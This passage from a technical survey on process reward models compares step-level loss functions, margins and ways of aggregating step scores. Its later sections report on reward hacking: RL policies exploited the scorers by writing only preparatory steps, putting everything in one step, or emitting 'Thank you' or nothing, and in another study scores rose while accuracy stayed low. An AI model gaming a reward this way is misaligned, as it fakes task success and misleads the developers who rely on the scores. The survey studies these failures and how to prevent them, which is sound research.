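P(j) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_{j−1} × (1 − p_j),

and the probability of no error is the product of all the p's. These T + 1 probabilities add up to 1, and the loss is −log P(j) for the labelled position. The formula is the supervised counterpart of the score S(j) in their unsupervised method, with the process reward model's own probabilities in place of an ordinary language model's.

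With the same probabilities as in the earlier bus example, where S(2) was −0.46, the loss for the annotator's label, step 2, is 0.46.

This loss is similar to cross-entropy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of the cross-entropy terms for the steps up to and including the first error. The loss drops the terms for later steps and adds up the rest instead of averaging them. For the Lyon trace, dropping the later terms removes the doubtful labels for steps 5 to 8.

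The disadvantage is that the model gets no training on anything that follows a mistake, so its scores there have no definite meaning and it can't learn to recognise a recovery. The training target is the same whether an agent corrects the hotel dates in step 5 or never does. It is also unclear how large the benefit is, because the gains that Gadetsky and colleagues report come from comparing sources of labels, not loss functions.

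### Ranking the steps of one trace

Li and Li's own loss, which they call PQM, ranks the steps of a trace against each other. It starts from the chance of reaching the right answer after step t, the quantity v(t) from the discussion of rollouts, with an ideal policy as the completer. Their Q-value is this chance on a log-odds scale:

Q_t = log(v(t) / (1 − v(t))).

A Q-value of 0 means an even chance.

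Li and Li work out how the Q-values in a trace should be ordered. Suppose a solution is correct so far, the next step will be correct with probability 0.8, and the chance of success is 0.9 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Before the step, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A correct step raises it by 0.16 and a wrong step lowers it by 0.64. So Q-values should rise slowly along a run of correct steps, drop sharply at an error, and keep falling through further wrong steps. Li and Li assume that a good policy usually continues a correct solution correctly, and that success is more likely from a correct state than from a wrong one. They checked this by sampling 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

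The loss contains one term for each correct step t:

−log [ exp(Q_t) / (Σ exp(Q_s) + Σ exp(Q_w + ζ)) ].

The first sum covers step t, all earlier correct steps and a starting value Q_0, which Li and Li set to 0. The second sum covers all the wrong steps. The margin ζ is a constant that raises the wrong steps' scores during training, so a correct step has to exceed them by a wide gap. The term is small only if step t scores higher than everything else in the denominator.

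In the bus solution, suppose the Q-values are 2 for the correct step and −1 and −3 for the two wrong ones. Without a margin, the loss term for step 1 is only 0.18, so training changes the scores little. With ζ = 4, the loss treats the wrong steps' values as 3 and 1, the term is 1.44, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The loss compares values only within one trace, but best-of-N selection compares scores across traces. Fixing the starting value at Q_0 = 0 gives those scores a common reference point.

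Li and Li trained process reward models on the Math-Shepherd labels with each loss and used each model to choose one of 128 solutions to each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems where the chosen solution had the right answer. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM-Plus is a larger set of grade-school problems.

| Test and policy | Outcome reward model | Squared error | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
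|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MATH500, MuggleMath-13B | 28.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| MATH500, Llama-3-70B | 43.2 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| GSM-Plus, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 58.3 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM-Plus, MuggleMath-13B | 54.5 | 59.1 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| GSM-Plus, Llama-3-70B | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 72.0 |

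With ζ = 4, PQM beats cross-entropy in all six rows, by 1.2 to 8.0 points. The rise from 39.8 to 51.4 that Li and Li highlight in their introduction is by far the largest difference in the table. Part of it comes from the cross-entropy model getting worse as it chose among more solutions. With 8 solutions, that model scored 43.6 and PQM led by 4 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the margin. In a further set of runs on slightly less data, PQM with no margin (ζ = 0) scored 36.4, 28.0 and 46.6 on MATH500 for the three policies, below the cross-entropy results for two of them. A margin of 16 was too large. Li and Li also tested a version that follows their theory fully by ranking the wrong steps among themselves. It scored lower (40.2 against 44.6 for the first policy, with ζ = 4), which they attribute to unreliable labels after the first error. The first-error likelihood is used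 for the same reason.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Qwen team's Zhang and colleagues, also compare the three losses in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. They mainly study a process reward model that also reads the trace backwards. One pass scores each step given the earlier steps, another scores it given the later ones, and a small network sets the weight of each score. They tested every loss with and without the backward pass, using three base models, three policies and the same two sets of problems. For best-of-N selection, the table gives averages over the 18 combinations of base model, policy and problem set. For finding the first error, it gives averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, where they used only one base model.

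| Loss | Best-of-N, forward only | Best-of-N, both directions | ProcessBench F1, forward only | ProcessBench F1, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.7 | 46.7 | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| Squared error | 44.3 | 47.7 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Ranking (ζ = 4) | 44.5 | 47.5 | 23.8 | 30.9 |

In forward-only selection, the ranking loss was best in 10 of the 18 combinations, squared error in 7 and cross-entropy in 1, but the averages for ranking and squared error were nearly the same. At finding the error, cross-entropy was best on three of the four parts of ProcessBench. This is probably because finding an error requires a cut-off between good and bad steps, which cross-entropy trains directly, while selection only requires a good ordering.

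The two papers report conflicting results for squared error. It did worse than cross-entropy in five of the six rows of Li and Li's table but better in 16 of the 18 combinations tested by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, although both groups trained on Math-Shepherd data. Results also differed between the papers for the same method. On MATH500 solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the ranking loss with a DeepSeek maths model and ζ = 4 averages 40.8 over Li and Li's five sample sizes and 32.2 in the later paper. That gap is larger than most of the differences between losses, so training details probably matter at least as much as the choice of loss.

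Adding the backward pass over the trace raised the cross-entropy average by 5 points, more than changing the loss did. With it, the three losses differed by only about 1 point in selection. But the backward pass needs a finished trace, so it can't help an agent choose its next step.

### Preferences over summed rewards

The losses so far need labels for steps. An older approach gets step scores from preferences between whole stretches of behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people watched two short clips of an agent at work. They picked the better one, called it a tie, or said that they couldn't compare the two, in which case the pair was left out of the data. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the total R is the sum of these scores. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

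P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

The loss is therefore the preference loss from the first section, with a sum of step scores in place of a single score. Christiano and colleagues point out that the sum has no discounting, and this amounts to assuming that people don't care when something happens within the clip. Later work on preference learning, such as *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), uses the same formula.

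The preferences constrain only the totals. In the first section, the corrected Lyon trace scored 2.0 and the faulty one 0.5, for a loss of 0.20. Suppose each of the eight steps in the corrected trace scores 0.25. The faulty trace could reach its 0.5 in many ways:

| Where the lost 1.5 points go | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Steps 5–7 | Step 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel booking | 0.25 each | −1.25 | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.5 |
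| The final message | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.25 each | −1.25 | 0.5 |
| Everything from the booking on | 0.25 each | −0.05 | −0.05 each | −0.05 | 0.5 |

All three rows give a loss of 0.20, so this comparison gives training no reason to prefer the row that identifies the mistake.

In general, replacing each step score r_t with r_t + φ_t − φ_{t−1} leaves the total unchanged, where φ_1 through φ_7 are any numbers assigned to the situations after steps 1 through 7, and φ_0 and φ_8 are 0. The total stays the same because each of φ_1 through φ_7 is added once and subtracted once. Setting φ_4 through φ_7 to 1.5 turns the table's first row into its second.

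This freedom is less harmful for reinforcement learning than it looks. Li and Li cite a 1999 result showing that two reward functions that differ in this way have the same best policy. But training will probably take longer to reach that policy if the penalty for a bad booking arrives four steps late. A developer also can't rely on the rewards to identify which step went wrong.

Comparing shorter stretches of the two traces limits how the total score can be divided among steps. If an annotator compares only steps 3 and 4, the scores have to differ within those steps, and moving the penalty to step 8 no longer fits the annotator's preference. Clips from the middle of a run provide this information, which preferences between complete traces lack. A developer can also restrict the form of the step scores. PRIME makes each one a sum of log-likelihood terms, which fixes the division by convention.

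### Training the score at every token

Nikulkov instead trains the score after each token k to equal the average final score of responses that begin with the same k tokens. The modified reward model whose score changed at the wrong Fibonacci number was trained this way.

Let r_k be the score after token k and r_K the score after the last one. The method adds two terms to the preference loss for each response:

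lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)², and smoothness = Σ (r_{k−1} − r_k)².

Two weights control how much each term counts. The lookahead term pulls every earlier score towards the final score, and the smoothness term pulls each score towards the next one. Training treats the later score as a fixed target in both terms, so noisy early scores can't pull the final score towards them.

Squared error trains a model to predict the average outcome. Suppose half of the training traces that begin with the first three Lyon steps end with a score of 2.0 and half with 0.5. The prediction after step 3 that minimizes squared error is 1.25. After step 4, the prediction should move to 2.0 if the hotel dates are right and to 0.5 if they are wrong, so the step's contribution is the change, +0.75 or −0.75. Because the changes add up to the final score, they are one way to divide that score among the steps, and they assign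 a loss to the step where the expected outcome became worse.

The two terms correspond to standard ways of training a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished output. As with rollouts, the resulting scores therefore measure how promising a response is, not whether each part is correct. If agents in the training data usually noticed a wrong booking and changed it, step 4 would lower the score very little. Nikulkov also found that the scores match the averages only approximately, with smaller errors later in the response.

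The benefit depends on model size. At the middle token, the new scores picked the preferred response in 57.6 percent of pairs with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 78.1 percent with 4 billion and 88.7 percent with 14 billion. At the last token, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the standard reward model's at every size. Nikulkov trained summed-reward models with log-likelihood terms on the same preferences. These did well at the middle token (74 to 80 percent) but were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the standard models on complete responses.

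Training only on final answers is a weak substitute for step labels when the goal is to find errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on right and wrong final answers averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, and the best summed-reward model trained on the same data reached 43.2. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on step labels, scored 73.5, so size doesn't explain the gap. The team's 72-billion-parameter model, also trained on step labels, scored 78.3.

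PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, normally needs a value model alongside the reward model. Using one temporally coherent model for both roles reduced peak memory use by 27 percent and the time per training step by 19 percent, and the resulting policy was about as good.

### Margins that grow with the difference

The preference loss takes no account of how much worse the rejected output is. A plan with one wrong step and a plan with four both count simply as "rejected". Structured prediction, an older branch of machine learning concerned with outputs such as sequences and trees, has a loss that does use this information. It comes from structured support vector machines and requires that

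s(reference) ≥ s(rival) + Δ(rival, reference)

for every possible rival, where s is the score and Δ measures how different the rival is from the reference, for example by counting wrong steps. The loss is the largest violation of this requirement,

L = max [Δ(rival, reference) + s(rival)] − s(reference),

where the maximum covers every possible output. The reference itself is among them, with Δ = 0, so the loss is never negative.

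Suppose a reference plan scores 10, rival A scores 9.5 and has one wrong step, and rival B scores 7 and has four.

| Rival | Score | Wrong steps (required lead) | Actual lead of the reference | Violation | Ordinary preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The reference already beats B comfortably, but by less than the four points required for B's mistakes. B's violation is larger than A's, so the update raises the reference's score and lowers B's. The ordinary preference loss would prioritize A instead, because A's loss is about ten times as large as B's.

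These margins give the scores a scale. When the loss is zero, every other output scores at least one point below the reference for each wrong step. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) note in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that the loss is also an upper bound on Δ for the highest-scoring output, though the bound is usually far from tight.

The result can only be as good as Δ. If Δ counts the steps that differ from the reference, a missing hotel night counts as much as a missing museum visit. A worse problem is that many good plans differ from the reference. A Lyon itinerary with a later train, another hotel and two other museums may be just as good, but the loss would push its score four points below the reference's because it differs in four places. Δ has to measure how much worse a rival plan is, which is harder to compute than how different it is.

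Maximum margin planning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. Ratliff and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a method for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering the goals behind an expert's behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that this problem has no unique solution, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every road has zero reward, any route a driver takes is optimal, and the margin rules out trivial solutions like this.

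The method works with costs, so lower is better. For a driver's route across a city, each training round goes as follows:

1. Calculate the cost of every road from its features, such as length and surface, using the current weights.
2. Make every road that the driver did not use cheaper by a fixed amount. This is the margin, and it favours routes that differ from the driver's.
3. Find the cheapest route on the altered map with an ordinary route planner.
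4. If the planner's route is not the driver's, change the weights so that the planner's route costs more and the driver's costs less.

A small penalty on large weights keeps the costs from growing without limit. The full formulation also allows some violations, because there may be no set of weights that fits every driver.

### Finding the strongest rival

There are far too many routes between two points in a city to list, but the planner can still find the lowest-cost one because both the total cost and the discount in step 2 are sums over roads. If Δ depended on the route as a whole, an ordinary route planner would no longer be enough.

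A reward model for free text reads the entire response and returns a score that isn't a sum of independent parts, so no known shortcut finds the response with the highest value of s + Δ. Daumé and Marcu (2005) observed in *Learning as Search Optimization* that the exact search was often infeasible even for the much smaller problems of their time, such as dividing a sentence into phrases and labelling its words at the same time.

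Daumé and Marcu built the learning into an approximate search. Their program builds an output piece by piece and keeps a short list of the highest-scoring partial outputs. If nothing on the list can still lead to the reference output, or the program finishes with a wrong output, it corrects the weights and restarts from the correct partial outputs. The margin version lowers the scores of correct partial outputs during training, so that they stay on the list only if they are better by a clear gap. They report that their method can outperform exact methods and uses less computing.

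The procedure depends on knowing whether a partial output can still lead to the reference. This is easy to check for phrase labels, but half a travel plan can lead to hundreds of acceptable plans in thousands of wordings. Deciding whether a partial plan can still become an acceptable one is close to the problem the evaluator is supposed to solve.

A developer could instead sample some rivals from a language model and compute the loss from the worst violation among them. This understates the loss whenever the sample misses a rival with a larger violation. The missing rivals matter most for reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

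### When the loss leads to the right choice

Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that max-margin losses are also often inconsistent when there are more than two possible outputs. This means that minimising the loss may not lead the model to choose the output with the smallest expected Δ, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Suppose there are three routes between two places. Forty percent of drivers take the first, and 30 percent take each of the others. Let Δ be 1 for any route other than the driver's. If all three routes have the same score, the loss is 1 for every driver. Raising the first route's score by 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.9 for the drivers who took it and raises it to 1.1 for the other 60 percent, so the average rises to 1.02. The average loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so training doesn't lead the model to score the most popular route highest. If 60 percent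 of drivers took the first route instead, the same change would lower the average to 0.98.

The example matches a general result. If Δ is a proper distance and one output has a probability of at least one half, the loss is consistent. Without such a dominant output, consistency requires that for any three outputs, some output, possibly one of the three, lies on a shortest path between every pair. The difference between ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 meets this condition, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove consistency for it and for all other distances along a tree. Squared differences don't meet the condition, and neither does a count of wrong steps if some step has three or more possible actions and any wrong one counts as 1. Plans are therefore a poor fit for this loss, since they usually have many options per step and seldom one dominant answer.

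Several modified losses avoid the problem. Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose one that restricts the maximum and is consistent in more cases. An existing variant, max-min-margin, is always consistent but takes more computing. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) constructs smooth losses with consistency guarantees for structured outputs. Training estimates the gradient by sampling, so it doesn't need an exact search for the worst rival. On tagging tasks with many possible labels per word, this was 23 times faster than a structured support vector machine. Language models can sample easily, but the space of free text is much larger than the space of tag sequences.

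Evidence from practice also favours losses based on probabilities. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared methods on real trips. With a simple linear reward, the margin method predicted the exact driving route 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent for a hand-designed rule and 45.2 percent for each of two probabilistic methods. With the most flexible reward, the margin method reached 46.8 percent and the probabilistic methods about 50 percent. The paper attributes the margin method's loss of popularity to its poor tolerance of noise. Maximum entropy, one of the probabilistic methods, makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(R), where R is the route's total reward, so it can represent drivers who prefer different routes. With only two routes, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips.

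### Margins in language-model reward models

Some reward models for language do use margins, but of a simpler kind. Lambert describes the version in Llama 2, a language model from Meta:

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin m depends on how strongly the annotator preferred one response. If the ratings were 5 and 2, m could be 3. A lead of 1.5 points would then give a loss of 1.70, compared with 0.20 without a margin. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew larger.

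Other results are similarly modest. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) set larger margins for pairs with a stronger preference. On data where the preferences were strong, the margin alone brought only minor improvements, though adding it to all the data helped. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) derives the margin from the reward model's own confidence, which avoids the cost of human ratings, and reports better accuracy. Both papers apply the margin to pairs of complete responses. PQM's ζ applies to steps, but it is the same for every wrong step.

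No one seems to have published a language-model reward model whose margin grows with the number of wrong steps, although one may exist. A developer could build one without much difficulty by inserting a known number of faults into a sound trace and using that number as m in the Llama 2 formula. For the two rivals above, the loss would be 0.97 for A and 1.31 for B, which ranks them in the same order as the structured margin does. The rivals would come from a fixed set, so training would need no search. Because each difference would be a deliberate fault, good alternative plans would not lose points for being different. The developer would still have to decide how many points a missing hotel night is worth.

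## Turning step scores into one score

The aggregation rule can change which output best-of-N selection returns. Suppose a trace has T steps with scores s₁ to s_T, each between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Combined score | What it assumes about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T | Good steps make up for bad ones, and every extra step adds value. |
| Mean | The sum divided by T | Good steps make up for bad ones, and a bad step matters less in a long trace. |
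| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T | Every step has to be right, and each one is a new chance of failure. |
| Minimum | The lowest score | One error ruins the output, and further errors do no more harm. |
| Last step | s_T | The final score already reflects everything before it. |

*VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a process reward model for several subjects, uses the minimum, the last score and the mean. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) interprets the product of the step scores as the probability that every step is correct. This interpretation holds if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that all earlier steps are. In practice the scores only approximate these probabilities, and multiplying them compounds small errors. Over 30 steps, a constant score of 0.97 gives a product of 0.40, and 0.95 gives 0.21.

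Here are two four-step plans. Plan A has one step that looks bad, and plan B has four that look doubtful.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | |
| Sum | 2.9 | 2.4 | A |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.6 | A |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.130 | A |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

If the third step of plan A fell from 0.2 to 0.1, its product would drop to 0.073 and plan B would win under that rule too. The mean would still favour plan A even if the third step scored 0, because the other three steps are enough to give the plan a mean of 0.675. A mean can therefore select a plan containing a step that the evaluator scores as certainly wrong. This effect is called compensation, because points from easy parts make up for points lost on an essential one.

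### The effect of length

If plan B had a fifth step that also scored 0.6, its sum would be 3.0, which is higher than plan A's. Adding any step with a positive score raises the sum, even if the step is mediocre. The product falls with each added step that scores below 1, even if the step is harmless. Adding two harmless steps with scores of 0.9 to plan A lowers its product to 0.118, below plan B's.

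The product penalizes longer plans, which is partly fair because they have more places to go wrong. But the number of steps also depends on how someone divides the text, since "Book the trains" could be one step or two. The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product, removes this penalty but brings back dilution. With it, the two extra steps raise plan A's score from 0.62 to 0.70.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how much this affects selection. He took pools of 32 solutions to the same maths problem, deleted one step from one solution, and replaced another candidate with the shortened version. In all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The product was also less stable than the minimum and the last score. For the Qwen team's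 process reward model, however, the gap between the product and the geometric mean was only 1 to 2 points and could be due to chance.

With that same model and unedited pools, the product and the geometric mean each found the right answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product found 372 right answers and the geometric mean found 369. But the two rules selected different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems, so final-answer accuracy is a weak test of whether a rule selects good reasoning.

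### Matching the rule to the labels

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what they estimate. If they estimate whether each step is correct, a low score on any step is evidence against the whole solution, so the product or minimum makes sense. If they estimate the chance of eventual success, as with rollout labels, later scores replace earlier ones, so it makes sense to use the last score.

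Suppose a solution begins with an unusual idea and its rollout-based scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The last score is the best estimate of the chance that the solution is right. Using the minimum, 0.4, would rank it below plan B because of an early doubt that the later steps settled. Multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times.

Experiments from three groups fit this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked much better than the product or minimum for several models trained on rollout labels. The product and minimum worked better than the last score when the labels came from people or judges. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that the last score worked best with soft rollout labels. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last score did poorly for models trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those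 trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

A process reward model works much like an outcome reward model when only its last score is used. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that a process reward model used this way still beat an outcome reward model, which suggests that step labels improve what a model learns even when the earlier step scores are ignored.

The evidence on averaging step scores is mixed. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the minimum worked far better than either kind of mean for scores of whether steps are valid. For scores of whether steps are redundant, which were less accurate, the means worked slightly better than the worst step's score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that the mean worked slightly better than the minimum in best-of-N selection, but they chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

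Noise probably explains part of this. The minimum depends on one step's score, so a single false alarm can give a good solution a low overall score. If a scorer wrongly gives low scores to 2 percent of correct steps, and these errors are independent, a flawless 50-step trace has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one false alarm.

### From selection to reinforcement learning

A weakness in the aggregation rule may never matter in best-of-N selection, because few ordinary outputs exploit it, but reinforcement learning can make such outputs common.

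Each rule gives the policy a different incentive. If the total is a sum of positive step scores, the policy can raise it by writing more steps. If the total is the minimum step score, an added step can lower it or leave it unchanged but never raise it, so the policy gains by writing less. For example, it can avoid a wrong booking by booking nothing.

Reinforcement learning also requires deciding how much credit each step gets. Selection rules don't determine this because they only rank complete outputs. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) was an early attempt to use selection rules in training, with the mean, product, minimum or maximum of the step scores as the reward for the whole response. The reason for using the maximum is that one decisive step may be enough, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that it performed poorly when used for selection.

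### PURE: a minimum in place of a sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the usual sum is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, replaces it with a minimum. Standard reinforcement learning credits step t with its return, which adds up the rewards from that step to the end:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t} r_T.

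The discount factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. In PURE, wrong steps usually get negative rewards. The range of the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, grows with the number of steps.

In the min-form return, w is the step with the lowest reward, and

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_T) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Every step up to the worst one receives the worst reward, since those steps led to it. The steps after it receive nothing, because they can't change the minimum. Cheng and colleagues implement this by changing the rewards and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

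r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ).

The fraction is a weight, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the step with the lowest reward. As τ approaches 0, that step keeps its full reward and the others drop to 0, so the ordinary sum with γ = 1 gives the min-form return. At τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, plan A's returns are about 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.00. The sum form gives 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9.

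Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. Steps 1 to 3 are preparatory thinking, and steps 4 to 9 attempt the solution. The example uses τ = 1 and γ = 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
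| Return, sum form | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Return, reweighted | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Training makes steps with positive returns more likely and steps with negative returns less likely. The sum form therefore encourages the thinking steps and discourages the solving steps, including step 4, which had a high reward. With the reweighted rewards, every step becomes less likely, and step 5, the first wrong one, has the lowest return. The drawback is that good early steps also become less likely, much as they would if the reward depended only on the final answer.

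#### Three kinds of reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues observed three ways in which their policies exploited the process reward model:

- **Only thinking.** Under the sum form, the policy learned to write high-scoring preparatory steps and never solve the problem.
- **One step.** Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline, an average taken from other responses to the same problem. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted it once per step, responses with more steps lost more. If two responses each earn 0.6 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a two-step response keeps 0.4 and a six-step response keeps nothing. The policy learned to put everything into one enormous step. A baseline computed over tokens avoided this.
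- **No steps.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these openings a high score because it couldn't see that no solution would follow.

The min form prevents the first kind of hacking but not the last. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with the sum form, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the min form and process rewards alone, training was stable for over 200 updates, but hacking began at update 270. They saw hacking in every experiment that used only process rewards.

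#### Results

The process reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K. Choosing among 1,024 solutions to each problem, it reached 62.6 percent on MATH and 91.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 57.4 and 89.7 for a majority vote.

Cheng and colleagues compared training with process rewards, outcome rewards from an answer checker, and a mixture in which only 10 percent of the 8,000 problems came with an answer. The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

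| Starting model | Before training | Process rewards only | Outcome rewards only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The runs with process rewards also matched the MATH-500 accuracy of the runs with outcome rewards in only about 30 percent as many updates. The mixture delayed or prevented hacking and needed only 800 answers.

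The 53.3 percent is weaker evidence for the mixture than it appears, because nearly all of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems. The mixture scored 82.5 there, and the other two methods each scored 60.0. On the remaining four benchmarks, it leads outcome rewards by less than 1 point. Results from the other two starting models support the mixture better, with leads of about 3.5 points on the same four benchmarks. All of these figures come from each run's best saved version, which favors runs that later collapse.

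Training could collapse even with the mixture. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, it collapsed at update 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive responses with correct answers. The answer checker accepted these responses, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

### The case against process rewards in training

The best-known rejection of process rewards is in the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1. The report lists process reward models among the project's unsuccessful early attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of intermediate steps is hard to judge. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining. DeepSeek instead used simple rules that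 checked the answer and the format.

The objection that a reward model can be hacked also applies to models that don't score steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes hacking with a reward model for helpfulness, where scores could rise while performance on complex reasoning fell. Only process rewards require defining and judging steps, which is harder for a travel plan than for algebra.

Later experiments support the warning about hacking. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths contest, using only process reward models' scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. The researchers attribute about 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. This was a harsh test, because a model that small can solve few AIME problems and so can gain little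 reward by solving them correctly.

The form of the reward hacking matched the aggregation rule. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score from Skywork's scorer, which estimates the chance of success, and the policy produced elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen team's scorer, which looks for errors, they used the lowest step score, and the policy wrote almost nothing, as in Cheng and colleagues' third case.

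A similar problem can arise when the policy is a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a judge to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human ones. Late in training, the process reward rose and the outcome reward fell because the judge was repeating the same critiques. The team changed the instructions for measuring similarity to require a check for repetition first.

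### What scorers respond to when input is missing

A policy can more easily exploit a scorer that relies on how a solution looks. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested for this reliance by removing or changing parts of the input. They used three process reward models and one outcome reward model to choose among solutions to maths problems, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork models and 8 for the Llama models. The table gives average accuracy over four problem sets.

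| Input to the scorer | Skywork process model, 1.5B | Skywork process model, 7B | Llama outcome model, 8B | Llama process model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
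| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the question lowered performance by almost nothing for the Skywork models and by 2 to 3 points for the Llama models. Substituting a question from another problem lowered it far more and eliminated the entire benefit of selection for the Llama models. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the scores substantially, often more than swapping the question did. Of the deletions, keeping only the final answer changed the scores the most.

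The data support only a milder version of Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the models check whether a text is consistent, not whether it solves the problem. A maths solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a scorer can often infer the question when it is missing. Giving these scorers a wrong question makes their results worse, which shows that they use the question when they have one. The results for the Skywork models are hard to interpret because selection gained only 2 to 3 points in the first place.

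Tiwari and colleagues found that scorers differ in how much their scores depend on the question. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen team's model mostly kept its scores high. Harmless rewording had little effect on either model's scores. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model gave some solutions the lowest possible score but left many other scores nearly unchanged. A scorer that overlooks the question would judge travel plans poorly, because a plan can be consistent but for the wrong weekend.

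### Step rewards alongside outcome rewards

Most replies to these objections keep the answer check and add step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the challenge as adding them without losing the reliability of checked answers.

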